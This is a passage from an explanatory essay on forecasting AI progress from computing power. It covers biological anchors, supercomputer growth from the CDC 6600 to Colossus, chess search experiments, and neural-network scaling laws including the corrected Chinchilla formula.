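Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to address that problem in the same year. She estimated how much computing it would take to produce a mind by training a learning system, rather than to run one, as Moravec had. She called her several guesses at the training compute required "biological anchors". Some started from the brain's processing power and assumed different lengths of time over which the system would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. She then projected the growth in training compute and the gains from better methods, and estimated when the two together would reach each anchor. The blog essay *Biological Anchors* reports her weighted result as a 10 per cent chance of "transformative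 AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

This partly addresses the weakness in the slow-running test, since it estimates the computation needed for the trials as well as for the finished program. It still depends on a known kind of learning working if given enough computation, and McCarthy had denied that anyone could guarantee this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. Moravec's own ratings illustrate the problem. He rated the brain at 100 million MIPS, based on what the retina does, but rated a person's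 general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. The brain's rating therefore varies by fourteen orders of magnitude depending on whether it evolved for the task. An artificial system will have its own strengths and weaknesses, and nobody can tell beforehand which end of that range it will resemble on a given task.

Defenders of Cotra's method reply that it gives a rough upper limit, not an exact date. If one wasteful route to intelligence becomes affordable by 2050, a better route can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky did expect machine intelligence sooner, because he thought researchers would discover new methods that could not be predicted from trends in the old ones. But the limit holds only if the wasteful route would actually produce intelligence.

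In 2022, Cotra brought her central estimate forward to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the same blog, finds that her general picture has held up well. Progress has come largely from greater training compute, and no discovery has yet overturned the trends as Yudkowsky expected. Her original date now looks about twenty years too late, although the retrospective can only compare it with today's forecasts, since AGI has not arrived. Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late, but so far not for the reason he stressed.

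Cotra's error came much more from the rate of growth than from the brain estimates. According to the retrospective, dropping all the anchors except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra had expected training compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, so each tenfold increase took just under 12 months instead of about 22. She had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her largest mistake was expecting methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200 per cent.

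## What computers and programs had become by 2000

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because it used an inaccurate growth rate. Kahn and Wiener's growth rate was much more accurate, although how much more depends on which machines one compares and how one measures their speed.

### From the CDC 6600 to ASCI White

The fairest test compares the most powerful computer of 1967 with the most powerful of 2000. The CDC 6600, which Control Data Corporation announced in 1964, was the world's fastest computer from 1965 to 1969, according to Computer History Wiki's *CDC 6600*. The sign on one of these machines, transcribed in Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (3 of 4)*, lists a speed of 3 million instructions per second and a memory of 131,072 60-bit words, or about 983,000 bytes.

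By the end of 2000 the fastest computer was ASCI White, which IBM built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to simulate nuclear weapons. According to Route Fifty's *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS* (2000), it had 8,192 processors and 6 trillion bytes of memory, and could do 12.3 trillion FLOP/s. The growth from one machine to the other, in an original calculation from these specifications, is

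speed: 12.3 × 10¹² ÷ (3 × 10⁶) = 4.1 million times;

memory: 6 × 10¹² ÷ 983,000 = 6.1 million times;

speed-memory product: 4.1 million × 6.1 million = 2.5 × 10¹³ times.

The product of speed and memory therefore rose by 13.4 orders of magnitude in 33 years, or tenfold about every two and a half years. This is far above Kahn and Wiener's cautious range of 5 to 10 orders, and near the middle of the 11 to 16 orders they got by extending the trend. Speed grew by 59 per cent a year and memory by about 60 per cent, almost exactly the rate that Bell and Gray gave for both in 1997. Designers also kept memory and speed roughly in balance. The CDC 6600 had a third of a byte of memory for each instruction per second, and ASCI White had half a byte for each FLOP/s.

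Some of these specifications are open to dispute, but the alternatives below all give results within the extrapolated range. ASCI White's 12.3 trillion FLOP/s is a theoretical peak. On Linpack, a standard test that solves large sets of equations, TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* lists the machine at 4.9 trillion FLOP/s at first and 7.2 trillion after improvements, which lowers the result to between 13.0 and 13.2 orders. The CDC 6600 could also have had more memory. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600* describes an optional extra store of up to two million words, about 15 million bytes, and a comparison with that store alone gives 12.2 orders. Starting instead from a more ordinary computer, the example machine with one million bits and 200,000 additions a second, raises the result to 15.5 orders, because its product is about 120 times lower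 than the CDC 6600's.

### Add time, separate processors and budgets

Kahn and Wiener divided memory by add time, however, and by that literal measure ASCI White improved far less. The CDC 6600 took about 300 nanoseconds to do an addition. ASCI White's processors ran at 375 million cycles a second, so an addition took at least 2.7 nanoseconds. Add time had therefore fallen by a factor of only about 112. Multiplying that factor by the growth in memory gives a rise of 8.8 orders of magnitude, which is within the cautious range and more than two orders short of the extrapolated one.

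The rest of the speed came from doing many operations at once. Each processor could do up to four per clock tick, so the whole machine could do about 33,000 in the time of one addition. Kahn and Wiener presumably meant add time only as a stand-in for speed, so 13.4 orders of magnitude is the fairer figure. But many processors can replace one very fast processor only if the work can be divided into separate parts. A program in which each step depends on the previous one would have run only about a hundred times faster on ASCI White than on a CDC 6600.

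ASCI White's memory was divided too, among 512 nodes. Each node had 16 processors that shared its portion of the memory and got data from other nodes over a network. A single node, counted as a computer by itself, was about 8 orders of magnitude ahead of the CDC 6600.

Most people in 2000 used much smaller machines. For *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) ran a commercial chess program on ordinary Windows computers. These computers had clock speeds of 300 to 500 million ticks a second and memories of 128 to 256 million bytes. The best could add two numbers in about 2 billionths of a second, 150 times as fast as the CDC 6600, and had 260 times its memory.

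| Computer of 2000, compared with the CDC 6600 | Rise in speed | Rise in memory | Rise in the product | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, by add time | 150 times | 260 times | 39,000 times | 4.6 |
| One node of ASCI White | 8,000 times | 12,000 times | 96 million times | 8.0 |
| All of ASCI White, by add time | 112 times | 6.1 million times | 690 million times | 8.8 |
| All of ASCI White, counting every processor | 4.1 million times | 6.1 million times | 25 trillion times | 13.4 |

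By late 2000 the best desktops had twice that clock speed, which raises the gain to 4.9 orders of magnitude, still slightly below the bottom of the forecast. But a desktop is hardly a fair test, because it cost a few thousand dollars, roughly a thousandth of the price of a CDC 6600 even before adjusting for inflation. Ordinary buyers had benefited from progress largely through lower prices. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, estimated that ASCI White was as powerful as about 50,000 desktop computers.

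Budgets for the largest machines had also risen. The CDC 6600 is listed at $7 million on the museum's sign and $2.4 million on the wiki, perhaps for different configurations, while Computable reported that ASCI White cost $110 million. American consumer prices rose about 5.5-fold between the two machines, so the real price was 2.8 to 8.3 times as high. If a buyer with three times the money gets three times the speed and three times the memory, the product of speed and memory rises ninefold. By this rule, the larger budget accounts for 0.9 to 1.8 of the 13.4 orders of magnitude. The remaining 11.6 to 12.5 are still within the extrapolated range.

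Measured growth over the period is smaller when speed is not multiplied by memory. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated computer power from performance and found that it grew by close to 50 per cent a year between 1940 and 2002. At that rate, power grows by 5.8 orders of magnitude in 33 years. This is consistent with the larger figure, since most of the difference comes from counting memory as a second factor.

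### Carrying the line to 2025

The growth continued after 2000. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 machines built for artificial intelligence. The leading one in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 Nvidia chips (probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s) and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware cost $7 billion.

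They do not calculate a speed-memory product, but the chip counts and Nvidia's memory sizes for the H100 and H200 are enough for an original estimate. Together the chips hold

150,000 × 80 billion + 50,000 × 141 billion = 1.9 × 10¹⁶ bytes.

The product is then 24.1 orders of magnitude above the CDC 6600's, having risen tenfold every 2.4 years over the 58 years from 1967. Between ASCI White and Colossus, it rose by 10.7 orders of magnitude in 25 years, or tenfold every 2.3 years. Kahn and Wiener's rate of tenfold every two to three years therefore still fits 25 years after their forecast ended.

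Growth since 2000 has been different, though, because speed rose 16-million-fold and memory only about 3,000-fold. Colossus therefore has about a ten-thousandth of a byte of memory for each FLOP/s, while ASCI White had half a byte. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, speed alone rises tenfold every two and a half years, as fast as the product of speed and memory rose before 2000.

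Cost and numerical precision also matter much more in this comparison. Colossus cost about 64 times as much as ASCI White, or 34 times after adjusting for inflation. The extra spending accounts for about 3.1 orders of magnitude, by the rule that three times the money gives nine times the product. ASCI White's speed is for 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than 16-bit ones. An H100 does at most about 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so precision accounts for another 1.2 orders. That leaves about 6.5 orders, or a tenfold rise every 3.9 years.

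At constant prices, growth slowed after 2000, but the old trend continued because companies spent far more and accepted less exact arithmetic. Whether to deduct the 1.2 orders of magnitude for precision depends on what the computer is used for. A weapons simulation may need 64-bit numbers, while developers routinely train AI models with 16-bit numbers and lose little.

### Albright's panel and the hundred innovations

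The growth in hardware tests only the predicted trend in speed and memory. No comparable record exists for the inference from that trend to human-like abilities, but Albright's 2002 evaluation tested a related set of predictions, the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. Eight experts from various sciences, drawn from both industry and universities, independently graded each prediction from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain mistake, and 5 ("What?") a prediction that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

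Muehlhauser reports that Albright averaged the eight judges' grades and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent passed. The rule was strict, since a single 3 was enough to fail a forecast that the other seven judges thought had come true, unless at least one of them gave it a 1. The judges also disagreed a good deal, especially about vaguely worded entries such as new techniques for keeping fit. Strictness was not the main reason for the low score, however, because the futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list alone and found that 49 per cent had clearly happened, with another 25 per cent close.

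Computers and communication scored about 80 per cent, while each of the eight other fields scored 50 per cent or less. Three of the four best-rated entries were cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. The four worst-rated were two entries on human hibernation, one on digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and one on cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

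Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. Computers and communication equipment were visibly getting better and cheaper in 1967, and lower costs let more people experiment with them, which kept the improvement going. He advises forecasters to look for other trends like this. The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Aircraft had also been getting steadily faster for sixty years by 1967, yet most airliners in 2000 flew no faster than those of the late 1960s.

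Even if Albright is right, his explanation covers only forecasts that existing uses of computers would spread. A company that could not afford a computer for its payroll in 1967 already knew what it would do with one, and other companies had the programs, so falling prices were enough to make the forecast come true. Nobody had written a program that could follow a conversation, so a company could not have bought one at any price.

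### What programs could do in 2000

By 2000, programs could do quite a few things that had seemed to need intelligence in 1967. Moravec wrote in 1998 that, after decades of little change, machines were "suddenly" reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. Banks used programs to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. People could dictate letters to a home computer once it had adjusted to their voice, and free websites gave rough translations of foreign-language pages.

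These successes were narrower than the list suggests. In the best-known cross-country drive, in 1995, a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, steered itself for about 98 per cent of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, but people worked the accelerator and brake. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA held a race for fully driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best covered less than 8 miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Dictation programs matched sounds to likely words, but they could not answer a question about the letter they had just typed. No program could learn an unfamiliar office job from a few spoken instructions, as a new employee can.

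Programs also failed at Go, the East Asian board game. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so a faster computer that searches every line can look only slightly further ahead. In 1998 a strong amateur gave one of the best Go programs an enormous advantage of 29 stones and still won.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine with a billion bits of memory would often pass for a person in typed conversation. This prediction is unusually easy to test because it included both an amount of memory and a date. A billion bits is 125 million bytes, almost exactly the memory of an ordinary desktop computer in 2000, so Turing was right about the memory to within a year or two. The supercomputer ASCI White had nearly 50,000 times as much, but no program came close to the standard he had predicted.

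The slow-running test answers much of the objection, open to a believer in raw power, that nobody gave artificial intelligence a fair trial on the largest machines. ASCI White was used for nuclear weapons work, and *AI's Sudden Boil* puts the power available to a typical AI program in 2000 at 1,000 MIPS, about 12,000 times less. Even ASCI White had only about an eighth of the processing speed Moravec had estimated for a human brain. But a laboratory with a 1,000-MIPS computer could have done in eight or nine days what ASCI White did in a minute, as long as the program fitted in its memory. If a program could have conversed intelligently on ASCI White, the laboratory could have produced a minute of that conversation in the same eight or nine days.

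Kahn and Wiener's actual claim was that computers could match or surpass "some" human-like abilities, and one very famous result bears it out.

### Thompson's experiments and Deep Blue

Chess is the best evidence that more computing capacity improves a program's performance, because a workable method existed from the start. In 1950 Shannon described how a program could look a certain number of half-moves ahead, score the positions it reached, and choose the move that led to the best score the opponent could not prevent. The same program plays better on a faster computer because it can look further ahead.

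Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much better a chess program plays when it looks further ahead. He had helped to build Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess that was the computer world champion in the early 1980s. In 1982 he had Belle play against itself, with one side looking exactly one half-move further than the other. Each match had 20 games, and the depths ran from 3 to 8 half-moves. He expressed the results as Elo ratings, the scale that chess federations use, on which a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent. Each extra half-move added 246 points on average. In 1983 he and his colleague Joe Condon repeated the experiment with 300 games at depths from 4 to 9, and found a gain of 217 points per half-move.

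Other programmers got similar figures from their own programs over the next fifteen years, but Heinz showed that their matches were far too short to establish them. If one side scores 15 points in 20 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true advantage runs from about 40 to about 480 rating points. He calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games to show whether the gain shrinks at greater depths. He then ran seven such matches with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs, at depths from 5 to 12. The gain shrank as depth increased, because the side that looked further won less often and drew more, though it still lost about as rarely.

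Thompson's results were still good enough for a forecast. In 2005 he recalled rough calculations from the early 1980s that a program would be world class at a depth of 12 or 13 half-moves. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and reached a depth of 8. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, examined about 200 million a second, or 1,250 times as many. If each extra half-move multiplies the positions by 5.5, as Thompson assumed, this buys

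log(1,250) ÷ log(5.5) = 4.2 half-moves,

for a total of about 12. Belle's rating was around 2,250 and Kasparov's about 2,850, so each of the four half-moves was worth roughly 150 points. That is less than Thompson had measured, as one would expect if the gain shrinks with depth.

In chess, forecasting performance from capacity worked because Thompson had a measured relation between the two, which Kahn and Wiener lacked. Chess also passes the slow-running test. Belle would have needed about 62 hours to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in three minutes, or about 100 days for a game of 40 moves. A patient opponent could therefore have played against a search nearly as deep as Deep Blue's fifteen years earlier.

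The date was much harder to forecast. Simon had expected a computer champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early, even though chess suited computers unusually well. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides on computer chess, recounts that in 1968 the international master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, but he lost one game, the first that a master had lost to a computer.

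Raw speed was also only part of Deep Blue's success. IBM's *Deep Blue* lists its general arithmetic speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s, about a thousandth of ASCI White's. Its strength came from 480 chips that could only generate and score chess positions. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) describes how he designed them and calls speed "secondary" though still important. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 could in principle have searched about a billion. The machine searched about a fifth of that, presumably because chips sharing one search often have to wait.

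### Modern chess programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested whether a better program could have matched Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov on a much weaker machine. The title refers to a period when computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, and limited how many positions it could examine, to imitate slower computers. In 10,000 simulated matches, its rating fell to Kasparov's level at about 68 MIPS, close to the speed of an Intel 486 home computer of 1994, which ran at about 70 MIPS.

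This was a simulation, and Hippke said in a comment on it that he had given Stockfish a billion bytes of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Real machines of the period usually had 4 to 8 million, according to a participant in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a forum thread about running the program on them. Having less memory seems to matter only moderately for chess, perhaps by a factor of two in speed.

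Converting MIPS into chess performance was a weaker step. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used direct measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines on old processors. This moved the estimated date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. Programs available at the time did not reach that level on a home computer until about 2006, so better methods gave about the same improvement as ten years of hardware growth.

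The revised date is uncertain. In Hippke's table, Kasparov's level corresponds to about 83,000 positions a move. At the 22.5 seconds a move he assumed when he set the ratings, that is only about 3,700 positions a second. He lists 1,000 for a processor of 1989 and 6,200 for one of 1995, so his own figures seem to point to the early or middle 1990s after all. He allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000. If the later date is right, the home computer of 1997 examined something like 30,000 positions a second, about 7,000 times fewer than Deep Blue.

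So beating Kasparov did not require a supercomputer, and a forecast of chess strength from hardware alone would have missed a large part of what was possible. But on slow enough machines, computing power still limited how well even an excellent program could play. When Hippke halved the number of positions Stockfish searched per move, it lost 14 rating points starting from 17.5 million positions, but 335 starting from 8,500.

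Programmers in the early 1990s also could not easily have written Stockfish. Its developers improve it by trial and error, testing changes by having the new version play thousands of very fast games against the old one. Ten thousand half-minute games take about three and a half days on an ordinary 2020 computer, which examines nearly 8 million positions a second. On the 1995 processor in Hippke's list, the same games searched to the same depth would take about twelve years.

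## Learning methods that turn computation into performance

The programmers of the chess program Stockfish 8 wrote its rules for judging positions themselves and used computers to test each change. After 2010, researchers in many other areas began letting computers make the changes too. They used neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, and had computers fit those parameters to examples. They then used extra computing capacity to find programs as well as run them.

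The parameters start with random values. The computer runs the network on an example, such as a photograph of a leopard, and compares the output with the right answer. It then uses a method called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for millions of examples. Friedberg's program of the 1950s made random changes and had to test each one. Backpropagation gives a useful direction for all the parameters at once, with roughly as much computation as running the network three times, so the computer never has to search through all the possible programs.

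Samuel thought that people would need a higher order of understanding before they could instruct a machine to be intelligent. With this method, they have to supply a network, examples and a measure of error, but they don't have to be able to explain how to recognise a leopard.

### The 2012 image network

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the network that persuaded most computer vision researchers to work this way. They entered it in a 2012 competition to identify the main object in a photograph from a thousand categories, with five guesses allowed. Their entry was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, and the runner-up 26.2 per cent. (The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2 per cent.)

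The network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many operations at once. The network was too big for one GPU's 3 billion bytes of memory, so they put half on each. Training took five to six days. They wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the GPUs' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

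In 1976, Moravec claimed that researchers already had solutions that lacked only computing power, but he could not produce one. Krizhevsky and colleagues had a working program whose results improved when they made it larger and trained it longer.

The basic method was also much older than the result. A prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how several groups discovered in the 1980s how to train networks with many layers by backpropagation. The results disappointed them, and many researchers concluded that learning in such networks was too difficult. According to the prologue, the networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". A lack of capacity therefore seems to have held back a working method for about twenty years.

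Large collections of labelled images had also been missing. Earlier ones had only tens of thousands of pictures, while ImageNet, the source of the competition's photographs, had over 15 million. Its creators paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service to label them. The epilogue to the reprint calls this dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Krizhevsky's team had also improved the method. In one test, a small network reached the same error rate six times faster with a simpler rule for each artificial neuron's output.

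### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most effective methods in seventy years of artificial intelligence research had been general ones that make use of more computation. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a method based on large amounts of search or learning overtook these programs.

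Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but statistical methods that relied less on such knowledge and more on computation did better. In Go, programmers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. Programs did much better when they combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. A researcher who assumes that a computer's power is fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but far more power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

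McCarthy had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of success. He thought that when a program relies on heavy computation, its designers have missed a mechanism. Sutton doubts that looking for the mechanisms is worthwhile. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for people to build in by hand, so researchers should build only methods that can discover those contents.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning methods still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. Convolutional networks, the type that won in 2012, apply the same small detectors all over a picture because a designer knew that an object can appear anywhere in it. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label its examples. The network can fail badly when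 designers leave something out. Brooks mentions one that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake he thinks no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

Brooks also objected to the resources required. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, chips were improving more slowly, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that we should count everything a solution requires, including human work.

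Brooks is right that computation alone did not produce these systems, and Sutton partly concedes this when he mentions that modern vision networks still build in convolution. This matters for a forecast based on hardware, because nobody can calculate when people will have the ideas they need. But one good design can serve many tasks. Researchers first used the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes one that learns from data on individual cells. Brooks's objection about cost has held for universities, but companies kept paying for larger machines, a trend he had called unsustainable.

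### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay gives a direction but no rate. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured one for language models.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that token. If p is one half, the loss is 0.69, and if p is one hundredth, it is 4.6. The average loss over a large amount of text measures how well the model predicts.

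Kaplan's team found that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents as −0.076, −0.095 and −0.050. Because these are small, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5 per cent. Halving the loss takes about ten thousand times as many parameters, or a million times as much computation. The relations were still very useful because they held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models to predict how well a large and expensive one would do.

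The total training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that a fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a larger model and longer training.

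Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any increase in computation on model size. With ten times the computation, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a large range of tests than Gopher, an earlier model that used the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and about a fifth of the data.

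Later studies traced much of the disagreement to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team counted and how it adjusted the training of small models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these studies and finds that Hoffmann's advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

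E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours and positions of points in a published graph, and found that the formula did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants too much. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, though Hoffmann's team had given it 20. The corrected formula agrees with the 20:

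loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658.

### A hundredfold increase in training compute

Suppose a company has a hundred times as much training compute as before. If it divides the increase equally between model size and data, it makes the model ten times as large and trains it on ten times as much data. The size term then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the data term by 10^0.3658, or 2.32. The table starts with a model of 7 billion parameters and applies two such increases. The middle row has the size and data of Chinchilla.

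| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.356 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first increase cuts the reducible loss by 56 per cent, from 0.356 to 0.157. Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, and halving it takes about fifty times as much compute. The total loss falls by only 9 per cent, because most of it is irreducible. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 11.4 to 13.9 per cent, and no amount of computation could raise it above 16.2 per cent.

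The last row is too uncertain to justify three decimal places. It extrapolates far beyond the models used for the fit, and Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, nearly half of the reducible loss in that row.

The constants also apply only to one kind of model and data. In the study of living cells, a fitted formula of the same form had exponents of 0.81 for model size and 0.57 for data. With those exponents, a hundredfold increase in training compute, divided equally between size and data, would remove between 73 and 85 per cent of the reducible loss. Researchers have to measure the relation again for each kind of data, much as Thompson measured the value of an extra half-move for his own chess program.

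Hoffmann's formula also assumes that there is always more text to learn from. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) drops this assumption and distinguishes cases in which computation, data or model size is the main limit. A company that has run out of fresh text gains less from a faster computer than the table indicates.

### Memory limits the model and speed limits the total

Kahn and Wiener's two quantities, memory and speed, set different limits. Memory limits N because the computer has to hold the parameters and working data for each of them. Speed multiplied by the time available gives the number of operations the computer can perform, which limits 6 × N × D.

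We can use the formula to test their measure on this task. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model just fills a computer's memory, and the company always trains for the same length of time. The product of speed and memory can grow a hundredfold in several ways.

| Change to the computer | Best model it can train | Reducible loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed grows 100 times | 7 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 0.214 | 40% |
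| Speed and memory each grow 10 times | 22 billion parameters, 443 billion tokens | 0.236 | 34% |
| Memory grows 100 times | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 0.356 | None |

The last computer could hold a much larger model, but would have to train it on so little data that the loss would rise. The first computer does best, but it could not keep improving this way for long, because with the model's size fixed at 7 billion parameters, the reducible loss can never fall below 0.182.

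In the middle case, memory grows tenfold but the best model is only 3.2 times as large. When model size and data grow equally, the number of parameters rises with the square root of the training compute. Training therefore needs much less memory than Amdahl's ratio would provide. Between ASCI White and Colossus, speed rose 16-million-fold and memory rose about 3,000-fold, close to the 4,000-fold rise that the square root predicts. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the price of memory and the need for bandwidth also influenced the design. But it suggests that Colossus has enough memory for its work, despite having so little for each FLOP/s.

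### Lower loss and greater ability

The scaling laws connect capacity to performance at predicting text, but getting from there to human-like abilities requires a further step.

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with difficult thinking. In a page that works through a sum, the digits of the answer are a few tokens out of hundreds. A model could improve slightly on all the other tokens and still get the answer wrong. A perfect predictor would also have to reproduce people's mistakes, since the text it learns from contains them.

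Small differences in loss can still accompany large differences in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3 per cent lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

New abilities may seem to appear suddenly partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes a task of twenty steps about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. Steady progress on the steps can therefore produce a sharp rise in success on the whole task. Forecasting that rise is hard because it requires knowing how many steps the task needs and how the accuracy of each one depends on the loss.

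Forecasters can now calculate fairly well how much a given increase in computation will reduce a model's loss, but they still need separate evidence about what the model will be able to do. Nobody has established what loss would correspond to human-level ability, or whether any value would.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since about 2024, companies have put much more computation into two other ways of improving language models. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This trains the model directly to solve problems, which reduces the gap between predicting text and doing a task. It works most easily for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the result.

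The other way to turn computation into performance is to let the model compute for longer before it answers. A language model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so it can do more only by producing more tokens. Companies train models to write long series of intermediate steps, try different approaches and check them. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion operations per token, so writing 12,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer takes about 240 times as much work as answering immediately. Chess programs also play better when they have more time to compute.

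*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports rapid growth in the computation used for reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, only 3.75 per cent of the computation used in the model's earlier training on text. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift of emphasis from training models to using them. It also stresses the "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. A better harness can improve performance without any change to the model.

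Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, but they level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the proportion of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^s).

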